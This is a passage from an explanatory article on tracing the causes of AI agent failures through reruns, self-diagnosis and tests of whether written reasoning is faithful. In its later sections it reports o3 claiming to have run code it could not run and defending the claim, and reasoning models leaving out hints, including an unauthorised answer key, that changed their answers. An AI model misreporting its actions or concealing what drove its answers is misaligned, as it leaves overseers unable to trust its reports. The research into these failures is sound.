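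effect(k) = 1 − P(bad outcome | redraw step k).

Shah calls this a *contrastive* estimate. If redrawing a step usually avoids the failure, the run could still have gone well at that point.

Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, so a harmless step can appear to have an effect. In the refund run, redrawing the harmless order lookup at step 2 would give the agent another chance to find the right page at step 3. CAR handles this with a *point-of-commitment* rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing later steps does not reliably change the outcome.

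### The refund run with invented rates

Suppose the shop restores the refund run to its state just before step 3 and reruns it from there ten times under each of three conditions. It uses a test payment tool so that no money moves.

| Change | Refunds in ten reruns | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | – |
| The search at step 3 returns the current page | 1 | 0.8 |
| The shop blocks the payment at step 5 | 0 | 0.9 |

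Blocking the payment at step 5 has the larger effect, but the error began earlier. A block would prevent any refund, even a correct one, so its effect doesn't explain why the agent tried to pay.

CAR does not name step 5 because its rule applies to steps that the agent redraws, and a block is a forced action. To apply the rule, the shop would restore the run to just before step 5, with the 60-day page and the words "within the window" still in the history, and let the agent decide again. If the agent issued the refund in all ten reruns, the effect of redrawing step 5 would be 0. The effect of redrawing step 4 would probably be 0 too.

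Redrawing step 3 would not help much either. The unchanged reruns already redraw it, and they end in a refund nine times out of ten. The effect is 0.1, which ten reruns cannot distinguish from zero, so no step would count as the cause under the rule. This suggests that the agent reliably opens whatever the search puts first, rather than having opened the old page by bad luck. Replacing the tool's result has an effect of 0.8, which shows the shop that this result is the cause. The shop should therefore fix the search or have the agent check the page's date.

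The rule would work as intended if the agent chose among several search results. Suppose redrawing step 3 led the agent to the current page more often and reduced the refunds to four in ten, while redrawing steps 4 and 5 changed nothing. Step 3 would then be the last step where a different decision could have prevented the refund.

### When two steps fail together

Testing one step at a time can mislead when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to approve refunds, and a late refund goes out only if the first agent uses the old policy and the second fails to notice. Correcting either mistake would prevent the refund, so each could seem fully responsible when tested alone.

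CAR uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for a failure among the steps. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the others. A step's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to S raises v, taken over all possible orders of adding the steps. Zhu and colleagues objected to using Shapley values for the parts of an agent system because most combinations of parts cannot run. In CAR every combination of steps can run, because the steps outside S are redrawn instead of removed.

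Shah checked this on a synthetic model that fails only if both of two steps go wrong. Let q be the probability that a redrawn step goes wrong. The model always fails when both recorded steps are kept, and fails with probability q² when both are redrawn. Together, the recorded steps therefore raise the probability of failure by 1 − q². Shah gives this as 0.91, so q is 0.3.

If the first step enters before the second, it raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, a gain of 0.21. If it enters after the second, it raises the probability from 0.3 to 1, a gain of 0.7. The average of the two gains, 0.455, is the first step's expected share, and the second step has the same share by symmetry. CAR estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. Its estimates added up to 0.909, and the exact total is 0.91.

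The contrastive estimates for the same model add up to too much. Redrawing the first step, which also redraws the second, gives an effect of 0.91, and redrawing only the second gives 0.7, for a total of 1.61. The point-of-commitment rule would name only the second step, although the failure needed both. In another synthetic model, where a single step decided the outcome, the contrastive method identified that step.

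These checks show that the calculations work when their assumptions hold. Planted causes are easier to find than real ones because the designer knows which steps matter, how often each goes wrong, and exactly what counts as a failure. A real run may have dozens of steps whose errors depend on one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that Shah's paper does not report a measurement of how often CAR's replays match the original run.

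### Editing the message and trying again

DoVer tests hypotheses on agent systems that do real tasks. Ma and colleagues developed it partly in response to uncertain labels. They reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the labelled step doubtful in 14, often because the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven of those cases, they found no clear error at the labelled step.

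DoVer therefore tests a separate hypothesis for each attempt:

1. A language model divides the run into attempts, which begin whenever the coordinating agent makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model proposes a faulty step and explains what went wrong.
3. It rewrites the coordinator's plan or its instruction to another agent.
4. DoVer restores the checkpoint, inserts the new text and runs the system three times.

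DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. Otherwise, it checks whether the agents followed the new text in at least two runs. If they did, it counts the hypothesis as partly validated when those runs got clearly closer to a solution and as refuted when they did not. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive because the agents didn't carry out the change.

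| Tasks | Attempts tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, the model's hypothesis was that a web-browsing agent could not find a data file. DoVer reran the task with an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After the researchers gave the agent a tool for this and improved its handling of PDFs, three inconclusive cases became solvable.

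DoVer compares the edited runs with the original failure, not with unedited reruns. The system might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so some of the validated hypotheses may be wrong. This is a particular concern for a further test on mathematics problems, where 49% of the edited attempts succeeded. The agents had solved 2,186 of the 2,400 problems the first time, so they could probably have solved some of the others by trying again without edits.

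"Refuted" may also be too strong. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions through a series of searches, notes that repairing the true early cause may leave the answer wrong because a later search still carries the corrupted information. An agent also sometimes recovers from a planted fault through a later search, so a real fault may cause no failure.

### Repaired or just lucky?

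To study the role of chance, Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs from three agent systems on web tasks and tried several ways of repairing them.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Runs repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start again without guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.7% |
| Restart from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
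| Restart from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Restart from a suspicious step with advice | 1 | 20.1% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again. The researchers conclude that these methods work mainly by giving the system another chance. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A single changed outcome is therefore weak evidence that a repair helped or did harm.

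A rerun can produce a correct answer without fixing the original mistake. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. Neither the original run nor any of the reruns found the weather records. One rerun still answered 30%, based on general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted it.

The result for suspicious steps is encouraging, especially because that method had only one attempt. But the researchers chose the step and wrote the advice together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They also did not restart the system from the same suspicious steps without advice, which would have measured the effect of chance more precisely.

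*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes that control. Its benchmark simulates an online retailer's back office, where agents handle refunds and may come across outdated policies, much like the invented shop. A language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The benchmark restores the earlier state, checking that every tool result is identical to the recorded one. The original agent then continues from that state five times with the replacement and five times with its own action.

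Agents restarted from a random step with nothing changed succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a useless diagnosis could have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures. Of the 13 models that proposed repairs, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant.

One failed run shows why each repair needs its own control. The agent had paid compensation for late deliveries, but it had either not sent the customer the required email or sent an incomplete one.

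| Replacement action | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send a different email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Refund a different amount at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The last column of successes shows that the new refund amount prevented the agent from recovering. Without that column, the change would look merely ineffective. The first two rows show that quite different changes can rescue the same run. Canale and Soulis therefore credit a model for an effective intervention even if it doesn't address the earliest cause.

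### Whose decision is it?

The result of a rerun applies to the agent that carries it out and may not hold for another agent. Liao and Liang took failed runs by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in a simulated household. They used different models to choose the best repair for each run, then measured how well the 7B model did with that repair. When a larger model from the same family chose the repair, the 7B model's probability of success was 0.25 lower than when the 7B model chose using its own reruns. Choosing with twenty reruns per repair by the larger model worked no better than choosing with two by the 7B model.

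The larger model sometimes succeeded without help where the smaller one needed it. In other cases, the two models benefited from different repairs. Even a newer version of the 7B model, given one round of extra training on successful repairs, was a poor substitute for the original. Using its choices lowered the original version's performance by 0.55–0.60.

The shop should therefore investigate the refund using the model version that issued it. If the shop has since upgraded the agent, rerunning the decision on the new version would show whether that version makes the same mistake, but not necessarily why the old one did.

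### Outputs that do not repeat

Language models normally choose their words partly at random. A tester can turn this off by setting the *temperature* to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable next token. Shah explains that a hosted model's output can still vary because the provider processes requests in groups of different sizes, which changes tiny rounding errors. Luan and colleagues ran every system at temperature zero, but restarting a failed run reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time. SymTrace raised this to 81% by replaying the steps before the failure.

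Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts a random sequence, may not make outputs repeatable either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and the outputs differed in all four comparisons. A model on a server they controlled repeated all 34 outputs. The hosted test was tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

Turning off randomness can also give the wrong answer about an agent that normally runs with it. Liao and Liang found that choosing repairs this way in the household tasks led to a probability of success 0.08–0.13 lower than choosing them from the agent's ordinary reruns. Keeping the agent's normal settings and comparing proportions is usually better.

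### Changed surroundings and irreversible actions

The world outside the agent may change between the original run and the replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay because there had been too many requests. The agent failed both times, but for different reasons.

Recorded responses can keep the agent's environment constant up to the checkpoint. After that, a changed agent may make a request that has no recorded response. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp regenerated runs with the hosted model, 52 of 56 calls departed from the original path. The shop would therefore need working copies of its order database and policy search as they were on the day of the refund.

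Some actions, such as sending a refund or an email, are unsafe to repeat. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses simulated ones. The shop could do the same, but its results would depend on how closely the simulation matched the real tools. For example, if the simulated payment tool accepted every request while the real one rejected duplicates, the agent might behave differently.

### How many reruns are enough?

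Ten reruns per condition are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely. For the current policy page, the effect is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. To distinguish a refund rate of 90% from one of 80%, the shop would need about 200 reruns per condition.

Testing every step can take a large number of reruns. The failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps, so ten reruns from each step would take 660 partial runs for an average failure, not counting controls. Shapley values require even more, since a run of only 20 steps has more than a million combinations of steps. CAR samples some of the possible orders and stops at a set limit, which makes the estimates less certain.

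Reading the trace first can reduce the number of reruns needed by narrowing the search to a few suspicious steps. Liao and Liang found that a few reruns per repair were often enough to choose among candidates. In the household tasks, three reruns with the agent's own model did almost as well as five, with a loss of 0.02. But reruns can identify the best repair only if it is among the candidates. When a language model named one step and suggested two replacements, the better replacement gained 0.37 on average, while the best of the suggestions at three fixed points in the run gained 0.64.

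## When the system reads its own record

The agent that made a mistake may be well placed to investigate it. Liao and Liang found that a small model's own reruns were a better guide to which repair would help it than a larger model's reruns. The shop could go further by giving the refund agent its own trace and asking it to explain the refund or correct the cause.

Such an agent would work through a loop:

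1. It detects a surprise, meaning a result that differs from what it expected.
2. It retrieves the part of its trace that bears on the surprise.
3. It forms a hypothesis about the cause.
4. It checks the hypothesis against other evidence or with a rerun.
5. It reports the cause, or changes something, such as its memory, instructions or code.

The refund run would never start this loop, because the agent set out to issue a refund and the payment tool reported success, as expected. If the shop's accounting software flagged every refund made more than 30 days after delivery, that flag could serve as the surprise. The agent could then find the policy page in its trace, check it against the current policy in case it was out of date, and report the difference.

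The most complete versions of the loop date from the 1990s, but engineers are still working on parts of it for ordinary digital systems. Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey propose a framework in which such systems identify and explain mismatches between expected and observed behaviour. In *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems* (2013), Morgan built tracing into the software that the rest of the system runs on, so that a developer can follow any behaviour back to the data and procedures behind it.

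### Meta-AQUA: matching failures to known patterns

Meta-AQUA reads simple computer-generated stories and tries to explain why the characters act as they do. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, describe how the system learns from its mistakes. As it reads, it stores each decision, the knowledge behind it and the result. When the story later reveals the true explanation, Meta-AQUA compares this with its own and classifies any mismatch.

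| Symptom | What Meta-AQUA did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | Expected one explanation | The story gave another |
| Impasse | Tried to find an explanation and failed | The story gave one |
| Surprise | Did not look for an explanation | The story showed that it should have |
| False expectation | Expected an event | The event never came |
| Unexpected success | Expected to fail | It succeeded |

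A symptom does not identify the cause. An impasse, for example, could mean that Meta-AQUA lacked the relevant knowledge or that it had the knowledge but could not find it in memory. To tell these apart, it has a library of failure patterns, each of which describes a way that reasoning can go wrong. Diagnosis works as follows:

1. Meta-AQUA uses the symptom to look up candidate patterns.
2. It fits a pattern to the trace, matching each part of the pattern to a recorded step or belief.
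3. It rejects the pattern if the trace lacks the events that the pattern is supposed to explain.
4. It examines the causes that the pattern proposes. If it cannot tell whether one of them holds, it sets the diagnosis aside until it learns more. If the evidence contradicts a cause, it must explain the contradiction or try another pattern.
5. The accepted pattern supplies *learning goals*, which state what knowledge should change. A planner then puts the available learning methods in a suitable order.

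In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA starts with the rule that dogs bark only at living things, and it learns from the story that they also bark when they detect drugs. It files this explanation under dogs that bark at containers. In the next story, a dog barks at a rug. A rug is neither a container nor alive, so Meta-AQUA finds no explanation. It first hypothesizes that it has never met such a case. When it tries to store the second story's explanation as new knowledge, it finds the earlier one and changes its diagnosis from missing knowledge to poor filing. It merges the two explanations and files the result under dogs that bark at possible hiding places.

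Cox and Ram tested three versions of Meta-AQUA on six series of stories, 166 stories in all. Each version earned one point for asking a question about an odd or interesting event, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. The full version averaged 93.7 points per series. A version that applied its repairs in random order averaged 76.0, and one that learned nothing averaged 46.7.

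In the series with the most learning, the full version answered 25 questions correctly, compared with 7 for the random-order version and 1 for the version without learning. The random-order version tried to learn more than three times as often as the full version. On one story it scored 6 points, one fewer than the version without learning, because learning methods can undo each other's effects. For example, one method might delete weakly supported memories just before another would have strengthened them.

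These results support planning repairs carefully, but they do not show how much Meta-AQUA gained from diagnosing its own trace, because both learning versions included the diagnosis. Cox and Ram left a test without it to future work. They also did not implement the last step of their algorithm, in which the system would check whether a repair had worked. The stories supplied the correct explanations, so Meta-AQUA did not have to discover its errors unaided.

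### Autognostic: checking a run against its own design

Autognostic diagnoses a system by comparing its behaviour with a description of how the system is meant to work. Stroulia and Goel explain in *Evaluating a PSM specification language in Adaptive Design* that this description breaks the system's overall task into smaller ones. For each task, it specifies the inputs, the outputs and how the two should relate. It also lists the knowledge the task uses and the alternative methods for doing it.

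Autognostic checks each task's output as soon as the task finishes. If the refund agent had such a description, the entry for the policy search might require that the page it returns be in force today. The 60-day page would fail that check at step 3, before any money moved. But someone would have had to think of the requirement first, as in the method by Vineis and colleagues.

Autognostic can also respond when a user complains about a result even though every task met its specification. It then searches for the cause from the overall task down. If a task broke its specification, the search starts at that task instead. Autognostic looks for three kinds of fault: a basic operation that does too much or too little, a badly organised sequence of tasks, and wrong or missing knowledge. It repairs the most serious candidate and runs the failed task again. If the task still fails, it looks for another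 cause, and it stops when the task succeeds or no candidates remain.

Stroulia and Goel attached Autognostic to a route planner called Router and gave it three training sets of 40 problems. Whenever Router failed to find the shortest route, Autognostic received that route as feedback and tried to change Router to produce it. In a separate experiment, the feedback was the route that took the least searching to find. The researchers then ran the trained Router on 150 problems and compared its results with those from before training. They report a statistically significant improvement in every experiment.

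The researchers had drawn the training problems from the same 150, so Autognostic might already have seen the answers to more than a quarter of the problems in each test. The repair check has a weakness too. When several methods suit a task, Autognostic picks one at random, so a rerun could succeed because it happened to pick a better one. Stroulia and Goel recognise that a repair that fixes one problem may not help in the long run, so they tested Router on a large set.

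### Livingstone: diagnosing a spacecraft from its sensors

In May 1999, NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent operate its Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of several days. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the system's three main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule, an executive carried out the schedule by sending commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out the hardware's condition.

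Livingstone received every command that the executive sent, along with simplified sensor readings such as "current is zero" or "current is not zero". It also had a model of each component. A switch, for instance, could be on, off, stuck on, stuck off, tripped into either position, or in an unknown condition. In simplified form, Livingstone looked for

m* = argmax P(m), over every m consistent with c and o,

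where m assigns a condition to each component, P(m) is how likely that combination is, c is the commands and o is the readings. It therefore chose the likeliest combination of conditions that did not contradict what the spacecraft had done and sensed.

When the executive commands the camera to turn off, Livingstone predicts that the switch sensor will read "off" and the current will fall to zero. If the sensor still reads "on" and current is still flowing, the switch is probably stuck. If the sensor reads "on" but the current is zero, the sensor is probably at fault. Livingstone could distinguish these faults because its model treated the sensors as components that might fail. A refund agent that treats every search result as correct has no comparable way to identify the search as the source of an error.

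After a diagnosis, Livingstone used the same model to find the least demanding set of commands that would restore what the executive needed. The mission team tested this by feeding the software false readings to simulate faults. In one scenario, the camera switch appeared to be stuck on. After repeated attempts to turn it off, Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera running. In another, the spacecraft's attitude drifted in a way that meant one of two thruster valves had stuck closed. Livingstone could not determine which, but the same change of control mode would compensate for either.

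Livingstone's models were deliberately only as detailed as the repairs required. Several physical faults can jam a switch, but Livingstone did not distinguish between them if the remedy was the same. Every component could also have an unknown fault, so Livingstone could diagnose a failure without inventing a cause. Zhu and Pu found that language models often do invent a cause when given ambiguous traces.

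According to Tech Briefs, Livingstone tracked only one hypothesis at a time and could settle on a wrong one. Its successor, Livingstone2, tracks several and can revise an earlier diagnosis when new readings arrive.

Bernard and colleagues report that Remote Agent met all its test objectives despite a couple of bugs during the flight. One bug left two parts of the executive waiting for each other, so the command to stop the engine never went out. Engineers on the ground had to work out why. Livingstone's models covered switches, valves, thrusters and other hardware, but not Remote Agent's own software. A program can diagnose only what it models, and designers may be most likely to leave out the part they trust to do the diagnosing. In case of such trouble, the mission team had kept a way to shut Remote Agent down with a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault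 protection.

### Accountability layers: an explanation from each part

Livingstone needed one model that covered every component. In a self-driving car, the camera software, laser scanner and route planner may come from different teams and work quite differently. Gilpin's accountability layers let each part produce its own explanation. An *internal explanation* gives the reasons for one part's behaviour and what those reasons depend on. All the parts express these explanations in a common symbolic language, so other parts can read and challenge them. A higher layer combines them into a *system explanation*, a mostly causal account of what the whole car did.

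For example, suppose the camera software labels an object as a mailbox while the laser scanner detects it crossing the road. Each subsystem's explanation could look reasonable by itself. A higher layer with a rule that mailboxes do not move could reject the label, make the planner treat the object as a possible pedestrian, and keep both original explanations for an investigator. Gilpin hopes systems built this way could anticipate failures as well as justify their actions afterwards. Further layers could hold corrections from people or a measure of confidence in each explanation.

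The 2023 paper is a one-page design statement without experiments. It does not specify how the higher layer should settle a disagreement when it has no rule as convenient as the one about mailboxes. The parts must also give accurate reasons, but a neural network that recognises objects does not normally produce symbolic reasons for its labels. Another program may have to supply them, and it could be wrong about why the network chose a label.

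### Reflexion and learning from written lessons

Language models removed the need for a handwritten library of failure patterns. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, has an agent attempt a task and scores the attempt. If it fails, a language model reads the trace and the score and writes a short lesson, such as "I searched the same drawer twice and should list the places I have checked". The agent keeps the lesson in memory for its next attempt. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same.

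With GPT-4, Reflexion raised the share of correct solutions on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from 80% to 91%, but lowered it on MBPP, another set, from 80% to 77%. The difference was largely due to the tests, which the model wrote itself to decide whether to try again. It stopped once a solution passed, but about 16% of the passing solutions on MBPP were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

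Shinn and colleagues also tried removing parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Solved |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt, no tests or lessons | 60% |
| Tests without written lessons | 60% |
| Written lessons without tests | 52% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the model sometimes changed solutions that were correct. With only 50 problems, each difference is four solutions, so these figures are only suggestive. Like the MBPP result, though, they indicate that a model rereading its own work needs some other evidence that the work is wrong.

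### Rewriting prompts and code from traces

Later systems use traces to make changes that apply to every future run. GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2025) improves an agent's prompts. It runs the current prompt on a few examples and gives a language model the resulting traces, with any written feedback, such as compiler error messages. The model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt only if it does better on the same examples, then tests it on a larger set. It also keeps several prompts that do well on different examples, so that one early success does not dominate the search.

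The researchers compared GEPA with reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights using scores alone. GEPA outperformed it by up to 20% on some tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs. A trace can show that a failed agent searched for the wrong name, which a score of zero can't show. But the methods also differ in what they change, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the trace.

Meta-Harness (2026) comes closer to isolating it. A *harness* is the code that decides what to store, retrieve and show to a model. A coding agent inspected earlier harnesses and proposed new ones, and the researchers varied what the agent could see. On a text-classification task, the median harness reached about 50% accuracy when the agent had the full traces and about 35% when it had only scores. Adding summaries of the traces to the scores made almost no difference.

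Zhu and Pu, by contrast, found that extra fields in a trace can make a diagnosis worse. The results probably differ because the coding agent could search the trace files and open them as needed, so it did not have to take in everything at once. Whoever writes a summary has to decide in advance which details matter. In the refund run, a summary that read "the agent checked the policy and approved the refund" would be true but would leave out the only detail worth fixing.

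AgentDebug (2025) also starts from a trace but repairs a single run. It classifies errors by where they arise, such as memory, reflection, planning or action, finds the earliest one that affected the outcome and gives the agent specific advice from that point. AgentDebug reports a relative increase of up to 26% in successful tasks. Some of that gain may come from the outside model that reads the trace, and some from the additional attempts, which alone rescued some of the failed runs in the tests by Luan and colleagues.

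### Blaming a step in its own run

An agent can also use its own diagnosis as a training signal. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is judged against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average and σ is the spread. A positive A makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future. If every attempt fails with the same score, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

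*My FAULT* (2026) has the agent divide the blame for a failure among its own steps. In one household task, the agent had to find lettuce and failed all eight attempts. In the attempt the paper examines, the agent searched five places, went back to the fridge at step 8, and then kept revisiting places it had already searched. The agent's diagnosis put the most blame on step 8, and a blind judge chose the same step. In a run from a model trained with GRPO, the judge blamed step 13, where the agent reopened the fridge. The training signal did not penalise that step, but it did penalise three steps whose output the software could not parse. The paper cannot show what the agent did in another comparison run because the software had not stored the agent's text.

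The researchers chose the lettuce example from the cases where the agent and the judge agreed, so it is a favourable one. Across 300 failed runs, the agent put the most blame on the step the judge had blamed in 82, or 27%. In a 20-step run, a random choice would match 5% of the time, so the diagnosis probably contains useful information. But the agent and the judge disagreed in most runs, and the judge itself could have been wrong.

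*POIROT* (2026) extends self-diagnosis to teams of agents. Each agent assesses its own actions and those of the other agents, using the context it had during the run, and the method combines their answers. The researchers compare the method with a single outside model that reads the full log once, on 121 failed runs from Who&When. A group of judgements may beat a single judgement whoever makes them, so a win over that baseline would not by itself show that agents have special insight into their own failures. A fairer comparison would be with a panel of outside models.

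### Reports of actions that never happened

Before an agent can diagnose its behaviour, it has to report that behaviour correctly. In April 2025, Transluce, which built Docent, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it told users that it had run Python programs, in one case on a laptop of its own. One user asked for a large prime number, and the model gave a number that it claimed to have tested. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model blamed a copying mistake and maintained that it had run the test.

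Transluce suggested several causes, including training that rewards confident answers. The model also wrote private reasoning before each reply, and another possible cause is that the software removed this reasoning before the next turn. A user who asked "how did you get that number?" was therefore asking about text that was no longer in the model's input. The model often produced a plausible story instead of stating that the reasoning was unavailable.

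Missing reasoning cannot explain everything, however, because the conversation still showed that the model had made no tool call, just as the refund agent's trace showed that no customer had reported a fault. To separate the effects of missing evidence from those of ignored evidence, a researcher could ask the same model the same questions about a run with its full log, with only the visible conversation, and with neither. Developers can check simple facts without relying on the model by using code to compare its claims with the recorded actions, as Vispute and Kadam propose.

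OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to admit its faults. The model answers a request and then writes a separate report, called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the original answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce the model's reward during training.

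*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of *hallucination*, in which a model states something false as fact:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The published figures add up to only 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it had not hallucinated. Roughly 22% of its confessions were false. A developer could use confessions to choose which answers to review, but should not treat a confession as proof of a fault.

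As the article notes, models do not confess to behaviour they do not know is wrong. A trained refund agent might admit that it had no evidence of a faulty item, but it would have no reason to mention the refund window, because it had checked the order against the page it was given. A confession also comes after the answer, when the refund may already have been paid. Alongside their diagnosis benchmark, Canale and Soulis test a supervising model that sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one of them. They treat preventing failures as a separate ability, since a model that can explain a failure afterwards may not be able to prevent it.

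### Whether an agent should investigate itself

An outsider can be given most of the information usually cited in favour of self-diagnosis, which is the agent's task, its instructions and everything it saw. The outside judge that Chen and colleagues tested found the faulty step more often when it had the complete inputs and configuration. If an agent outperforms an outside reader who has only the messages, the fuller information may be the whole reason. An outsider cannot easily reproduce how the agent responds to a change, so the agent has an advantage in testing repairs, but it may have no comparable advantage in reading its own transcript.

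The main argument against self-diagnosis is that the weakness that caused a mistake may also keep the system from finding it. An agent that failed to check the date on a policy page may not notice the omission when it reads its record. *POIROT* cites earlier studies that found models rarely detect and correct their own reasoning failures without outside feedback. In one of those studies, by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 got 95.5% of a set of school mathematics problems right, but its score fell to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers without being told which were wrong.

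Models may also be less likely to correct errors in their own words than the same errors in someone else's. Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in a model's own output and in a user's message. On average, the 14 models he tested failed to correct about 64% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models could find the errors but did not do so unprompted. As a simple precaution, the shop could present the trace to the agent as another system's work and ask what went wrong.

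Relabelling the trace would not remove every bias. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models can recognise their own writing to some degree and tend to rate it more highly than people do. Using a different model avoids some of this bias, although models trained on similar data can miss the same errors. METR's investigators had a related problem when GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, even though most of those agents ran on a different model.

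The risk is greatest when a wrong diagnosis leads to a permanent change. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents from their records, therefore assigns responsibility for a failure before learning from it. For each confirmed failure, it collects the complete trace, the tool results, the instructions and tool definitions the model received, recent changes to them, and the version of the judge that flagged the failure. Where possible, it then reruns the case, varying the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If the reruns do not isolate a cause, it keeps several possible causes or labels the case "unknown".

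These precautions keep the model from learning to work around a fault in another part of the system. Suppose the shop trained its agent to refuse refunds after 30 days because the search kept returning the 60-day page. The refunds would look right until the shop changed its policy again. The agent would then ignore the correct page, and the search would still be broken. *CARE* also judges each action against the instructions in force when the agent acted. By that standard, the agent was right to follow a 60-day policy if the shop had given it one, and the policy search needs fixing. The agent's message about a faulty item would still be its own failure under either policy.

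## Whether written reasoning and internal activations show the real cause

Part of the evidence that the policy search caused the wrong refund is step 4, where the agent wrote "within the window" before it paid. Those words match the trace, but an agent that approves every request could also have written them. To test whether written reasoning produced a decision, researchers change what the model reads or writes and see whether the decision changes. They can also examine the computation inside the network.

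### The hint test

The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

If the professor's opinion changed the answer but the reasoning discusses only the chemistry, the reasoning has left out something that made a difference.

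Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. In some of their prompts, the answers to the worked examples followed a pattern, such as always being option A. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that such cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but that the models' explanations never mentioned them.

Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write at length before they answer. Anthropic gave two of these models six kinds of hint in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The hints included a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The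 reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that included it.

Models also change their answers by chance, and the study corrects for this. Suppose a question has n options, p is the share of answers that switch to the hinted option, and q is the share that switch to some other option. The estimated share of switches that the hint caused is

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p).

With four options, p = 30% and q = 10%, about 5% of answers would go to each of the other two options by chance, and presumably 5% to the hinted one as well. The hint then accounts for the remaining 25 of the 30 percentage points, so α is 25/30, or 0.83. Dividing a raw mention rate of 25% by 0.83 gives a corrected rate of 30%.

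Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each kind. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. In these runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

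These rates depend on how the cases are scored. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore come from differences in scoring.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. But a short answer leaves out most things, and a keyword search cannot show whether the model relied on a hint or mentioned it in passing. Either way, a customer who sees only the final message learns much less than a tester who can read the reasoning.

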